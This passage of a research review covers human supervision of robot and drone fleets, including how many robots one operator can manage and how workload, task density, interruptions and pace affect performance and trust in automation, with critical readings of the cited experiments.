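The pilots worked differently as the fleet grew. One sent drones to finish the smaller buildings first when supervising a small fleet, but wanted only to "keep everyone safe" with a large one. Another said that fifteen drones took too much attention to pilot manually and that it was easier to leave them alone. A third kept mentally checking how well the drones were spread out, which surfaces were nearly finished, the warning sounds and the batteries. The designers describe this as a move towards exception-based supervision, in which the operator stops trying to improve the plan and deals with problems as they arise. The unlicensed pilot, however, put more planning into the largest fleet, placing waypoints before take-off to prevent trouble later.

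The designers' fan-out calculation helps to explain the change. From trials with three other pilots and the design of the mission, they estimated how often each drone would need attention and for how long:

- rerouting, 0.4 times per seven-minute mission, for 51 s each time;
- manual flight after a satellite failure, 0.4 times per mission, for 38 s;
- relaunching after a charge, once every 526 s, for 5 s.

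Together these come to an average interaction of 24.8 s every 263 s, and dividing 263 by 24.8 gives 10.6 drones. By the same estimates, five drones would need 47 per cent of the pilot's time, ten would need 94 per cent and fifteen would need 141 per cent, so a pilot with fifteen drones has to skip some of the work. Rerouting accounts for about half of the total, and it is the one task a pilot can skip without leaving a drone stranded. Without it, fifteen drones would need 69 per cent of the pilot's time. Pilots who gave up planning were shedding the work that mattered least to safety, a response to overload that Wong and Seet list in their review.

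These calculations leave out the time pilots spend watching and the possibility that several drones will need help at once. A fleet of ten would be almost impossible to run as planned. The designers treat 10.6 as an upper bound because delayed signals, poor video and higher stakes would lengthen interactions with real drones and shorten the periods when the drones can be left alone. They consider 5 to 10 drones a more practical range. If an operator should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the threshold described earlier, the same estimates allow seven drones.

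The pilots disagreed about how many drones were best. Most of the professionals thought five was realistic for real flights, while two licensed pilots preferred ten as a compromise between efficiency and mental load. Two amateurs, one of whom had taken part in the trials, liked fifteen because it covered the most ground. One licensed pilot would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

The pilots intervened less in the larger fleets, and they said this was because they did not have enough attention to spare. So their reliance on the automation rose with their workload, but the experiment did not measure their trust in it.

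### Searches with four, eight and twelve robots

Wong and Seet list earlier experiments in which participants reported higher workload with the largest fleet. Ruff and colleagues tested up to four drones, Adams tested one, two and four ground robots, and Trouvain and Wolf tested two, four and eight robots. In Adams's experiment, higher workload was also associated with slower missions, more collisions and more operator errors.

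In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008) had people search a simulated disaster site for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots. Team performance improved from 4 robots to 8 but fell from 8 to 12, whereas the drone study found only diminishing returns. Workload rose at each step, and performance per robot fell. The researchers put the limit for direct human control at between 8 and 12 robots.

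To find out why, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, split the job into exploring and looking for victims. Lewis and Sycara describe the experiment in detail in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*. It had three groups of 15 participants, and each participant worked with all three fleet sizes. One group did the whole job, setting waypoints for the robots, watching the camera pictures, and marking on a map each victim they found. The second group only explored, covering as much ground as they could. The third group only looked for victims, panning the cameras while the robots followed a typical route taken from the exploring group. They could pause a robot to mark a victim.

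In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) compared people who both steered robots and looked for victims with people who did only one of these tasks. They reasoned that if one task scaled as poorly as the whole job, and the other scaled better, the first was the bottleneck. The results pointed to steering. People doing the whole job covered about as much ground as those who only steered, but with twelve robots they found only half as many victims as those who only looked, presumably because they missed many while setting waypoints. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should automate navigation first and leave the recognition of victims to people.

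The experiment also offers indirect evidence about situation awareness. To mark a victim accurately, an operator must relate the camera picture to the robot's position and heading, and then to landmarks on the map. Lewis and Sycara therefore treat the size of the marking error as a sign of awareness. Marks became less accurate as the number of robots grew, both for people doing the whole job and for those who only looked for victims, although the second group was more accurate throughout. That group had less to do, so the difference may reflect spare time as much as a better understanding of where the robots were.

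The papers on the peak at eight robots probably share much of their data, so the peak is better counted as one finding than as several. Velagapudi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report it in almost identical words, and the later papers describe the same three groups and fleet sizes. Because the studies tested only three fleet sizes, the true peak could also be anywhere from five to eleven robots.

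Letting software steer the robots did help when researchers tried it with a real path planner. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien, 2010), 30 pairs of people searched for victims with 24 robots for 25 minutes. Half of the pairs set the waypoints themselves, and the other half left this to the planner. Pairs who set waypoints found an average of 12.3 victims, compared with 15.9 for pairs who used the planner. When pairs set the waypoints, an average of 4.3 robots never received any and another 7.7 received only one set, so about half of the fleet contributed little or nothing.

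The planner's advantage came from covering more ground, since pairs with and without it both found about two victims per 100 square metres. The planner also made the camera views harder to keep up with. Victims passed through a camera's view unmarked about 70 times per session with it, compared with 43 times without it. Scerri, Velagapudi and colleagues (2010) compared the same two methods in *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning* and found that the planner significantly improved performance but did not significantly reduce workload.

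A fleet can also keep up its output while doing worse by another measure. In Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, the number of objects people brought out rose with fleet size up to six robots and then levelled off. But people with six or eight robots left more robots behind when the maze blew up. Some had misjudged how fast the robots moved, and some had sent too many back in near the end. As the fleet grew, people also chose the right robot to help less often, compared with a simulation of the best choices. The best fleet size, four to six robots, depended on a score that counted a lost robot as heavily as a collected object. If the robots had been cheap and the objects valuable, a larger fleet would have been best.

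### What moves the limit

The limits in other studies differ just as much. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* coped fairly well with three drones and found it harder to manage more than six. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, concluded that an experienced operator can supervise up to 15 unmanned aircraft efficiently. The operators were doing different jobs, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

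How quickly an operator's work grows with the number of robots depends on what each command has to accomplish. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, describe this growth with notation from computer science. If the robots work independently and the operator instructs each in turn, the work grows in proportion to their number n, written O(n). Drawing a search area on a map for the whole fleet is O(1), since it takes the same effort for five robots as for fifty. When the robots depend on one another, the work grows faster than their number, written O(>n). For example, if two robots are pushing a box and one pushes its corner too far, the operator has to correct the other, and then the first needs attention again. Even two robots can fully occupy an operator in this kind of task, according to earlier work cited by Wang, Lewis and Chien.

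This kind of dependence may explain why six drones seemed so much harder than three in the one-to-many study. Its discussion attributes the difficulty to interactions between drones, which it describes as growing exponentially. If only pairs matter, the growth is slower than exponential but still steep, with 3 pairs among three drones and 15 among six. The software reduced the problem by grouping drones into teams that the operator could direct as units. However, participants encountered the larger fleets later in the session, so fatigue and practice may also have affected how hard those fleets seemed.

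Designers have to decide in advance how robots will respond to commands given to the whole group, which makes the group hard to redirect when conditions change. Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment in which 32 people guided a simulated swarm that gathered information from places that appeared at random. In open terrain, the swarm did better with an algorithm written for the task than with human guidance. Among obstacles and walls, people who could select some of the robots and give them new instructions did better than the algorithm. A large O(1) fleet may therefore be easy to supervise but leave its operator with little to contribute.

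The limit also depends on the display. With live video, a victim can pass out of view while the operator is helping another robot. The Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon researchers tried replacing the video with panoramic photographs, which the robots took at chosen stops and stored on the map so that operators could search them whenever they had time. The researchers expected this to help most in large fleets, where operators would struggle to keep up with live video. But when Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) compared the two displays with 4, 8 and 12 robots in *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search*, overall performance was very similar.

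Operators marked victims' locations slightly more accurately with live video than with photographs. Lewis and Sycara report that operators found nearly the same number of victims with either display when a mark could be up to 2 m from the victim. When the mark had to be within 1.5 m, operators with photographs found substantially fewer than those with live video. A rescue team that must dig at the marked spot might therefore prefer live video, even though it forces the operator to keep up with the robots. Live video also let operators drive closer to a victim before marking it, which may explain the better accuracy even if awareness was the same with both displays.

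In the mixed-reality study, pilots struggled to select moving drones in the display's crowded miniature and used the status list instead, which took their attention away from the map. They suggested grouping the drones by building and planning more of the mission before take-off. Either change could let a pilot supervise more drones without making the drones more capable, but the designers have not tested them.

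Reviews also emphasise the setting. *A meta-analysis of human-system interfaces in unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) swarm management* (Hocraffer and Nam, 2017) analysed 27 papers on interfaces for groups of partly autonomous drones. Ernst et al., who design displays for fighter pilots directing drones, cite its conclusions about adapting such interfaces to particular users and missions. *How many Robots is too many?* selected 35 studies from 658 records and describes information on one-person fleets as scarce. A limit averaged over a group of operators may be too high for some of them, and the review calls for research on how operators' individual characteristics affect these systems.

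The limit could also depend on how long the operator works. The missions lasted seven minutes in the mixed-reality study, eight in the maze and 25 in the search with 24 robots. An operator who can manage ten drones for seven minutes may become too tired to manage them for a whole shift. Long quiet periods could also make a small fleet harder to supervise than it looks in the laboratory. *FleetScape* warns that its results may not carry over to prolonged supervision or to urgent work such as search and rescue.

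All three of those experiments also used simulated robots. In the maze, every robot always had its exact position. The simulated drones sometimes lost their position and drifted in the wind, but the pilots did not have to deal with failing radio links, and a crash would have had no consequences for them. People may accept a larger fleet under such conditions than they would over a real city. In the studies by Porat and colleagues with experts in the field, the research question changed from how many aircraft one operator could control to how best to distribute missions among several operators and aircraft.

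## Experiments that vary the density and pace of tasks

In most of the experiments on fleet size, more robots also meant more tasks. To isolate the effect of extra tasks, Abioye and colleagues varied the number of targets in their simulated search of a park, with 120 people they recruited online. This tested their hypothesis that denser tasks lower trust and performance.

### Eight pictures or twelve

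Each participant ran two eight-minute missions. The park held eight targets in one mission (five casualties and three decoys) and twelve in the other (seven casualties and five decoys). Half of the participants began with the sparser mission, so that practice would not favour either.

The experimenters also varied picture quality, this time between participants. One group had to judge every target from a coarse picture. The other could request a detailed picture, which appeared only after an available drone had flown out from its base, photographed the target again and returned. After each mission, participants completed the NASA-TLX, seven items from Jian's trust checklist and eight questions about how well the mission had gone.

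| | Coarse only, 8 targets | Coarse only, 12 targets | Detail on request, 8 targets | Detail on request, 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.27 | 2.09 | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Workload | 4.13 | 4.15 | 4.72 | 4.95 |
| Perceived performance | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
| Share of casualties found | 74% | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| Pictures judged correctly | 73% | 73% | 82% | 90% |
| Casualties dismissed as something else (group total) | 42 | 41 | 29 | 20 |

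Density had no significant effect on rated trust, workload or perceived performance, so Abioye and colleagues rejected their hypothesis. With four extra targets, average trust fell by 0.17 points in one group and rose by 0.03 in the other, while the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the groups were about the same size, a cautious calculation from these figures rules out an average fall of more than about 0.4 points, or a third of a standard deviation, but a small effect could have gone undetected.

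The researchers based this verdict on the questionnaires, and the simulator's records are less clear. Participants found a smaller share of the casualties in the denser mission, and the drop was larger for people who could ask for detailed pictures. The interaction between density and picture quality was significant, but neither drop was significant by itself (p = 0.10 with detail and 0.35 without). Abioye and colleagues attribute the interaction to the wait for detailed pictures. People found more casualties in the denser mission, about 4.2 out of seven compared with 3.6 out of five, but they also missed more, so whether performance got worse depends on which of these a rescue service counts.

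### Why the extra targets hardly registered

Workload also barely changed, rising by 0.02 points for participants with coarse pictures and by 0.23 for those who could ask for detail, with a standard deviation of almost 2. Participants reported that they were not overloaded, so their steady trust ratings are weak evidence of how overload affects trust.

The simulator's records suggest this was because operators judged more pictures when more were available and had no growing backlog to worry about. Across both groups, participants judged an average of 4.5 pictures in the sparser mission, or one every 107 s, and 7 in the denser one, or one every 69 s. That was 56 per cent of the eight targets and 58 per cent of the twelve. The drones had to fly near a target before the operator saw anything, which kept the pictures from arriving all at once.

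Abioye and colleagues report a mean "classification duration" of 265 s with coarse pictures and 284 s with the option of detail. Seven judgements of that length would not fit into eight minutes, so these figures probably show how far into the mission people answered rather than how long each judgement took. The share of time that operators were busy remains unknown.

Operators also adjusted how they worked in the denser mission. Those who could ask for detail did so for 41 per cent of the pictures they judged, down from 57 per cent in the sparser mission. Asking less often reduced waiting and may have kept the workload ratings down. Accuracy still rose, from 82 to 90 per cent.

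The two missions also used different targets, and that rise may have occurred simply because those in the denser mission were easier to recognise. The share of decoys changed too, from 38 to 42 per cent. If every casualty found led to a judgement, people in the sparser mission judged fewer than a third of the decoys and people in the denser one more than half. Some of the drop in the share of casualties found may therefore have come from the layout of the park and where the casualties lay in it.

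The statistical test was also less sensitive than the design allowed. Each person supplied two sets of ratings, but the reported degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers treated the 240 questionnaires as coming from 240 different people. Comparing each person's ratings between the two missions would have removed much of the variation between people.

Even a perfect test of this comparison would have revealed little about trust under strain. The drones did not fail more often or propose worse allocations when the number of targets went up, so participants had no new reason to doubt them unless the extra work itself lowered their trust.

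### More work and more trust

Picture quality did change the ratings of workload and trust. People who could ask for detail reported a higher workload than those with coarse pictures (4.84 versus 4.14, averaged over both missions) and also more trust (2.53 versus 2.18). They judged fewer pictures (656 versus 720) but got a higher share right (87 per cent versus 73 per cent). They dismissed 49 real casualties, while the group with coarse pictures dismissed 83.

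The comparison shows that a heavier workload can go with higher trust. The busier group's extra work came from participants choosing to ask for detail, and the swarm gave them something useful in response. Waiting for a second picture that settles a doubtful case could easily raise both workload and trust, without either causing the other. The comparison does not show how an unwanted queue of tasks would affect trust.

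The evidence for a difference in trust is also weaker than it looks. The analysis counted each participant twice, which makes a difference between groups seem more statistically significant than it is. If participants' two trust ratings had a correlation above about 0.2, which is very likely, an analysis that counted each person once would probably not have found a significant difference in trust. The difference in workload is large enough to remain significant after the same correction.

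### Loads heavy enough to hurt

Other experiments raised the demand much further without adding drones. In *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload*, Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues describe a simulation in which 21 students supervised 16 drones whose video feeds switched on and off. A feed stayed on for ten seconds, and about one in five showed a target. The students' main job was to spot the targets, but they also had to steer drones around a no-fly zone, stop fuel leaks and answer chat messages. One of these side tasks came up about every 20 seconds.

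In the light condition, three to five feeds were on at a time, which left two or three seconds to look at each. In the heavy condition there were 13 to 16, which left less than a second. In pilot tests, people's NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and performance differed significantly between the two conditions. In the main experiment, accuracy on the target search was 88 per cent during light periods and 64 per cent during heavy ones.

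Accuracy on the side jobs hardly changed, at 95 and 94 per cent. This is surprising, because the experimenters had told the students to put the target search first and had given it the most points. Operators may have neglected the search because a leak or a no-fly zone produces a warning, while a target on an unwatched feed disappears without one. An operator who is unaware of missed targets might feel that they are doing well, which is another reason to be careful with self-rated performance.

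Unexpected events can overload an operator even when their average rate is low. Cummings and Mitchell describe the experiment behind their wait times more fully in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Operators of four drones faced seven or thirteen changes of plan in a 30-minute session. A new threat, a new target, a failing drone or an order from a superior could force a change. The harder session averaged one change every 2.3 minutes, but the experimenters bunched the changes, with two or three falling within a minute of one another.

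Performance scores dropped significantly in the harder sessions, as did operators' ability to answer questions about what would happen next. Their understanding of the current situation declined only marginally. The software sometimes sent a chat message saying that a target was no longer on the list. Operators attacked one such target in the easier sessions and seven in the harder ones. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the harder sessions and two in the easier ones, but that accounts for only a small part of the increase.

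Overloaded operators coped in different ways. Cummings and Mitchell plot the drones' routes for two of them. One concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and let a drone clip a hazardous area. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling over a target for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. By the time that operator ordered two drones home, the mission was badly compromised. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that concentrating on fewer drones for a while works better than dividing attention among all of them. This is plausible, but with so few overloaded operators, it is hard to tell whether the strategy or the operator's skill made the difference.

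Some operators made their own situation worse by asking headquarters to postpone strikes. They asked more often in the harder session, to spread out the work, but each request took time, and late requests were unlikely to be approved. Operators who were already behind therefore gave attention to requests that often achieved nothing. The four extra targets in the park search did not have this effect, because leaving a picture unjudged created no further work.

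Counting tasks is a poor way to compare these experiments. The people searching the park judged a picture every 69 s and reported almost no extra workload, while the drone commanders faced a change of plan only half as often and some were overwhelmed. Replanning takes longer than judging a picture, has deadlines, and affects the rest of the schedule. The harder session had both more events and tighter bunches, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rate from that of bunching. The queueing calculations suggest that bunching alone could cause serious problems.

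### Interruptions

Many of an operator's tasks interrupt the job of watching the robots. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues studied whether the content of an interruption matters. They had 39 people watch recorded video from either four or nine wheeled robots driving through a building. Occasionally a robot stopped, circled on the spot or swung from side to side, and the participant had to select it and report a fault.

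Each participant completed three two-minute monitoring sessions, one of them without interruptions. In the other two, a notification appeared every 15 to 40 s, which would have meant about four interruptions per session. In one of these sessions, the notifications led to a screen where participants answered questions about a possibly faulty robot. In the other, they led to a short message for a colleague, which participants had to retype.

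The interruptions raised workload, and the unrelated messages raised it more than the questions about robots. With nine robots, only the messages raised it significantly. On a 20-point scale, participants rated switching to the messages 2.8 points harder than switching to the questions, and returning to the robots afterwards 3.2 points harder. This fits the idea that operators keep some of the relevant knowledge in mind when the interruption is also about robots.

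Interruptions did not significantly change performance. People reported about the same share of faults and took about as long to report them with or without interruptions, while the number of robots made a large difference to both. Dahiya and colleagues suggest that interruptions had little effect because people could see at a glance that a robot was circling. Interruptions would affect performance more if supervisors had to remember where each robot was going and why.

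More importantly, if a robot went wrong while someone was typing a message, the researchers started the clock only when that person returned to the monitoring screen, to keep the length of the interruption out of the response time. The result therefore means that people monitored about as well between interruptions as they did without any. In a working fleet, a robot stuck in a corridor also waits while its supervisor types, so the finding of unchanged performance would not hold for downtime.

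The higher workload reported in the interrupted sessions may also have a simpler explanation. Participants did everything they did in the uninterrupted session plus about four extra jobs, and they might have reported just as high a workload if the same messages had come in one batch at the end. The difference between messages and robot questions is more informative, since both sessions included extra jobs, though retyping a sentence may just be more tedious than answering questions about a video. Dahiya and colleagues recommend holding back unrelated tasks while the operator is monitoring, which seems sensible in any case because it also shortens the waits they did not count.

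### How fast the robots move

Abioye and colleagues write that a complex situation with "high dynamics" increases demand on the operator. This is a reasonable premise for design, since faster change ought to increase demand, but it is not an experimental result. They cite *Swarm View*, a 2021 paper by Bluhm and colleagues that surveys earlier literature and proposes a design for showing swarms on military command displays. Bluhm and colleagues did not measure anyone's workload, so their paper does not show how much pace matters.

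The easiest way to vary pace is to change the robots' speed. In Olsen and Wood's maze races, faster robots sharply reduced fan-out. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Human-Swarm Interaction on Subjective Time Perception*, had operators work with up to 15 real robots. Time seemed to pass more slowly for the operators when the robots moved slowly, and seemed shorter when there were more robots. Faster robots also increased flow, the absorbed state between boredom and anxiety in which a task matches a person's skill. Other researchers have found that people who only watch a swarm report more arousal, or feeling stirred up, when the robots move faster, and that smoother movement makes watching more pleasant.

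The same group then kept the speed constant and varied the number of moving robots. In *From One to Many* (2024), Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues placed 15 small robots in a 2.2 by 1.6 m arena and activated between one and 15 of them. The active robots wandered at random at 0.2 m/s, fast enough to cross the arena's width in eight seconds. Eighteen people tried to keep them inside by pressing a single button, which made all the active robots spin on the spot for up to three seconds. Each person did 24 trials of one, three or five minutes.

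When more robots were moving, more approached the edge each minute, so the experiment varied the rate of events as well as the number of active robots. Pressing the button to turn one robot away from the edge could also point another towards it. Participants rated the task as more difficult and more arousing as the number of active robots increased, and they found five-minute trials more difficult than one- or three-minute trials. With one active robot, they experienced less flow than with most of the larger numbers, and time seemed to pass more slowly than with any of them. Adding robots beyond three did not noticeably change how fast time seemed to pass. The number of robots did not affect participants' estimates of a trial's length in minutes.

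It is fairly safe to conclude from these experiments that operators notice pace. Neither experiment by Kaduk and colleagues measured trust, so they don't show how pace affects it. Their reported outcomes are operators' feelings about the task and don't include how many robots escaped. A higher arousal rating may also be a good thing, since someone watching one slow robot may be close to the bored end of the inverted U, where a little more excitement would help.

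### Sudden and gradual changes

Hunt and colleagues tested whether an operator's reported workload depends on how many drones they were watching a moment earlier, an effect of workload history, in swarms that change size. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and afterwards participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

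Thirty-four people took part in two studies. In the first, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Ratings were compared only between clips with the same number of drones, to see whether the preceding clip made a difference. For example, viewers rated a clip of ten drones after a clip of twelve, after one of eight, and after another of ten.

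When the number of drones fell slightly, workload ratings were the same as or higher than when the number had not changed, a pattern Hunt and colleagues call workload residue. When the number rose slightly, ratings were the same or lower, which they call easing in. Both patterns appeared with changes of two drones and of four, though residue was less clear at four. Neither appeared with changes of eight or more. Among small changes, size made little difference to accuracy, but large increases lowered it and large decreases raised it.

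Hunt and colleagues interpret the vanishing effect as a reset, in which a large change startles operators and removes the influence of what came before. Some comments support this, such as one participant's remark that a jump from few drones to many "increased my stress and decreased performance". However, average surprise ratings were modest, at 2.3 out of 5 for increases and 1.9 for decreases. The researchers had also predicted that larger jumps would push workload ratings further from the no-change level, but the ratings moved closer to it. They arrived at the reset explanation from the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

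The ratings can be explained just as well without lingering strain. Participants rated dozens of clips in a row, and if ten drones look much like twelve, a viewer may well repeat the number they gave a few seconds ago or change it only slightly. The rating would then stay too high after a small decrease in swarm size and too low after a small increase. When the swarm doubles, the viewer would notice and choose a new number. Measurements of heart rate or pupil size might distinguish the two explanations, since they do not depend on the viewer's memory of the last answer. Hunt and colleagues give standard errors but no significance tests, and describe the results of the first study as modest.

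The clips leave out most of what a supervisor does. Software can usually detect that a drone has disappeared, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, and operators would spend more time giving the drones tasks and handling new problems. Seven seconds is also very little time for residue to build up. The effect could be stronger or absent after twenty hard minutes with a large swarm.

Devlin and colleagues studied sudden changes in load over longer periods and with a fuller set of tasks. Besides sessions of constant light and constant heavy load, the students did two 15-minute sessions in which the load rose and fell five times. In one session, the number of active feeds jumped straight from the light to the heavy level. In the other, it climbed over about 40 seconds, by one to three feeds every 10 seconds. Each rise was followed by two minutes of heavy load.

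Response times did not differ significantly between sudden and gradual rises, and accuracy on the target search was slightly better with sudden ones. About half of the students did the sudden session first, so the comparison is sound for an operator who goes through several rises in a quarter of an hour. It may not apply to an operator who suddenly faces an emergency after a quiet morning, because the students soon learned to expect another rise.

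Devlin and colleagues also found that changing load produced better performance than constant load. In heavy periods, overall accuracy was 82 per cent in both sessions with changing load and 73 per cent when the load stayed heavy throughout. In light periods, it was 93 to 96 per cent with changing load and 86 per cent with constant light load. They suggest the changes prompted people to keep reassessing how much effort the task needed. If so, a manager might deliberately vary an operator's load.

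But every student did the constant sessions on the first day and the changing ones on the second. By then they had practised for at least half an hour and had a night's sleep, and practice alone could have produced the whole improvement. Fatigue is another confound, because the constant heavy load lasted 15 unbroken minutes and the bursts lasted only two. The research on workload transitions mentioned earlier found that changes in load could impair performance, and this experiment is only weak evidence against that finding.

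Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add drones in small steps, to ease operators in, and to consider removing them in large steps, to clear the lingering effects of the earlier workload. The evidence for a gradual build-up is mixed. In their own clips, small increases kept workload ratings low and large ones reduced accuracy. But the students who faced sudden rises did at least as well as they did with gradual ones. Adding drones slowly also slows an urgent search, because drones waiting to be added are not searching.

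## Experiments on trust when the operator is busy

The park search did not show how a heavy load affects trust, because its participants hardly felt busier with twelve targets than with eight. Other researchers have given people more to do and asked how much they trusted the automation helping them. Most of these experiments used a single automated aid, such as a warning light in a flight simulator. They show how load can affect trust, but not whether the effect is the same with a fleet of robots.

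### What load might do to trust

An overloaded operator might blame the robots for what goes wrong and trust them less. Frustration with the job may also make the operator think worse of everything involved in it. An operator who gets only a few hurried glimpses of the robots can form a worse impression of them than they deserve.

A heavy workload might instead raise trust, or at least reliance, because a busy operator needs the help. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, cite earlier research in which a higher workload increased trust and made people less likely to check the automation, even when it was unreliable. They also cite studies in which people stopped using automation when a task became hard, because they felt vulnerable or less in control.

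Trust might instead depend on how well the robots work and hardly at all on how busy the operator is. An operator who saw nine out of ten searches succeed would then give about the same trust rating after a quiet shift as after a busy one.

Trust may also affect workload, since wary operators intervene sooner and, as Kohn and colleagues report, look at the automation more. Ranes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Park and others in which people reported higher workload as they lost trust in unreliable automation.

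A correlation between high workload and low trust therefore does not show that high workload lowers trust. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to change the workload while keeping the automation equally reliable.

### A warning light that is wrong three times in ten

Karpinsky and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2018. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) describe it and try to replicate it in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*. Participants used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, NASA software that gives one person several flight-like tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square while monitoring engine gauges. A warning system helped with the gauges, but it was only 70 per cent reliable.

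When the target needed more frequent corrections, participants trusted the warning system less, although it was just as reliable. The trust questionnaire had three parts, and ratings fell for what the system did and how it worked, but not for the purpose its designers had in mind. Participants also looked at the gauges less. Karpinsky and colleagues concluded that people who were busy with the joystick had formed a less accurate and less favourable impression of the warnings.

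This makes it harder to measure trust with eye tracking. Researchers often read frequent glances at automation as a sign of distrust, but here people looked at it less and also trusted it less. A busy operator may look at the automation less only because something else needs attention.

Sato and colleagues suspected that participants had neglected the gauges because doing poorly had no consequences. They repeated the experiment with 40 people and told half of them that anyone who performed badly would have to do it again, though they never carried out this threat. Everyone did one 20-minute session with easy tracking and one with hard tracking. Each session had 20 warnings, 14 genuine and six false alarms. The table shows the average ratings of the warning system's performance for the 38 people in the analysis.

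| | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of a repeat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of a repeat | 45.2 | 48.5 |

Harder tracking went with lower trust in the group without the threat and higher trust in the group with it. Sato and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with an effect and without one. The Bayes factor was 4.6 for a difference between the groups in how load affected trust, which is moderate evidence. The evidence within each group was much weaker, with a Bayes factor of 1.9 for the rise in trust under threat and 0.75 for the fall without it, which slightly favours no change. Averaged over both groups, the data were about four times more probable if load had no effect on trust. The finding in the paper's title, that trust increases under high workload with risk, therefore has little support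 by itself.

It is also doubtful that participants experienced the workload that title describes. They rated their workload at 49.8 with easy tracking and 51.7 with hard tracking, on a scale from 6 to 126, and the evidence favoured no difference. Harder tracking did make people who were looking at the gauges more likely to look back at the target next. But Sato and colleagues acknowledge that it may have kept people's hands busier without demanding much more thought. Like the park search, the experiment provides little evidence about operators who feel overloaded.

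The design of the warnings also makes the attention explanation less convincing. Participants had to respond to every warning, and the right response depended on whether a gauge had really gone wrong, so anyone doing the task properly would find out about each false alarm, however busy they were. Load could still distort their impression of the warnings if they mistook genuine ones for false ones. Participants responded wrongly to 26 per cent of genuine warnings when tracking was hard and 19 per cent when it was easy, but the evidence for a difference was weak, and some of the errors may have been misclicks.

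Chance could also have affected the trust ratings, because participants gave them halfway through each session, after roughly ten warnings in random order. One person might have had two false alarms by then and another four. This would not favour either level of load, but it adds noise to an experiment with only about 20 people in each group.

### What people put first

If busy people trust a warning system less because they prioritise the joystick task, telling them which task to prioritise should change the result. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) tested this with another 40 people in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*. The researchers added a third task, keeping two fuel tanks topped up, and doubled the warnings to 40 per session, with reliability still at 70 per cent.

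After practice, half the participants had to track more accurately than their own average, which made tracking the priority. The others had a target worse than their average, so they could give the other tasks equal attention. The researchers expected harder tracking to lower trust in the first group and make little difference in the second.

Instead, harder tracking lowered trust in the warning system's performance among people who gave the tasks equal priority, and did not affect trust among those who put tracking first. This counts against the original explanation, because trust fell in the group that had the most freedom to watch the gauges. The explanation might still be right if the people who put tracking first paid so little attention to the gauges at both difficulty levels that harder tracking could hardly reduce it further. Alternatively, people who tried to do all the tasks equally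 well may have felt more strain and blamed the warning system for it.

The 2022 paper also reverses the result of the earlier experiment on risk. In that experiment's figures, trust rose with load in the high-risk group, but the paper describes the experiment as showing that load lowers trust only when people perceive a high risk. Readers who know the experiment only from the 2022 paper will think that the two results agree when they conflict.

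Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), in *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, found that the number of interruptions affected how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation. This might be because an interruption takes a person away from the automation for a while, whereas harder tracking, which can lower trust, competes with it all the time.

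Load may also change how people learn from experience. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports evidence that load affects only some of the ways people revise their trust in an AI aid from one decision to the next. If, for example, busy people reacted less to each success or failure, those who started out trusting a poor aid too much or doubting a good one would take longer to correct their view. Load would then raise average trust in one experiment and lower it in another, depending on what people expected at the start. None of the three warning-light experiments tested this, but it could explain conflicting results better than a general rise or fall in trust.

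### Relying on automation without trusting it more

Ranes and colleagues used a version of the same software to study how people use automation as well as what they say about it. The participants were 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flying hours. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, doing four tasks at once: tracking a target, monitoring gauges, managing fuel and answering radio calls. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance dropped too far. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

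The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not. Their stated trust in the automation did not predict whether they followed prompts, whether they handed over tasks without being asked, or how long they left the automation on. These results fit the idea that busy people rely on automation because they need it.

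The link between workload and reliance is only a correlation. Every trial mixed easy and hard stretches, in one of two orders, so Ranes and colleagues did not compare easy trials with hard ones, and the evidence comes from the aviators' own ratings. The prompts also appeared only when an aviator was already doing badly, and a sudden difficulty could have made the aviator feel both busier and more willing to accept help. With 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between trust and reliance.

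Whether the aviators handed over a task seemed to depend more on the task than on their opinion of the automation. They handed over fuel management without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and gauges in 24. Tracking and fuel management need constant adjustment, while radio calls and faulty gauges need attention only now and then. A drone supervisor might likewise leave steering to the software but keep judging pictures, even if the software were equally good at both.

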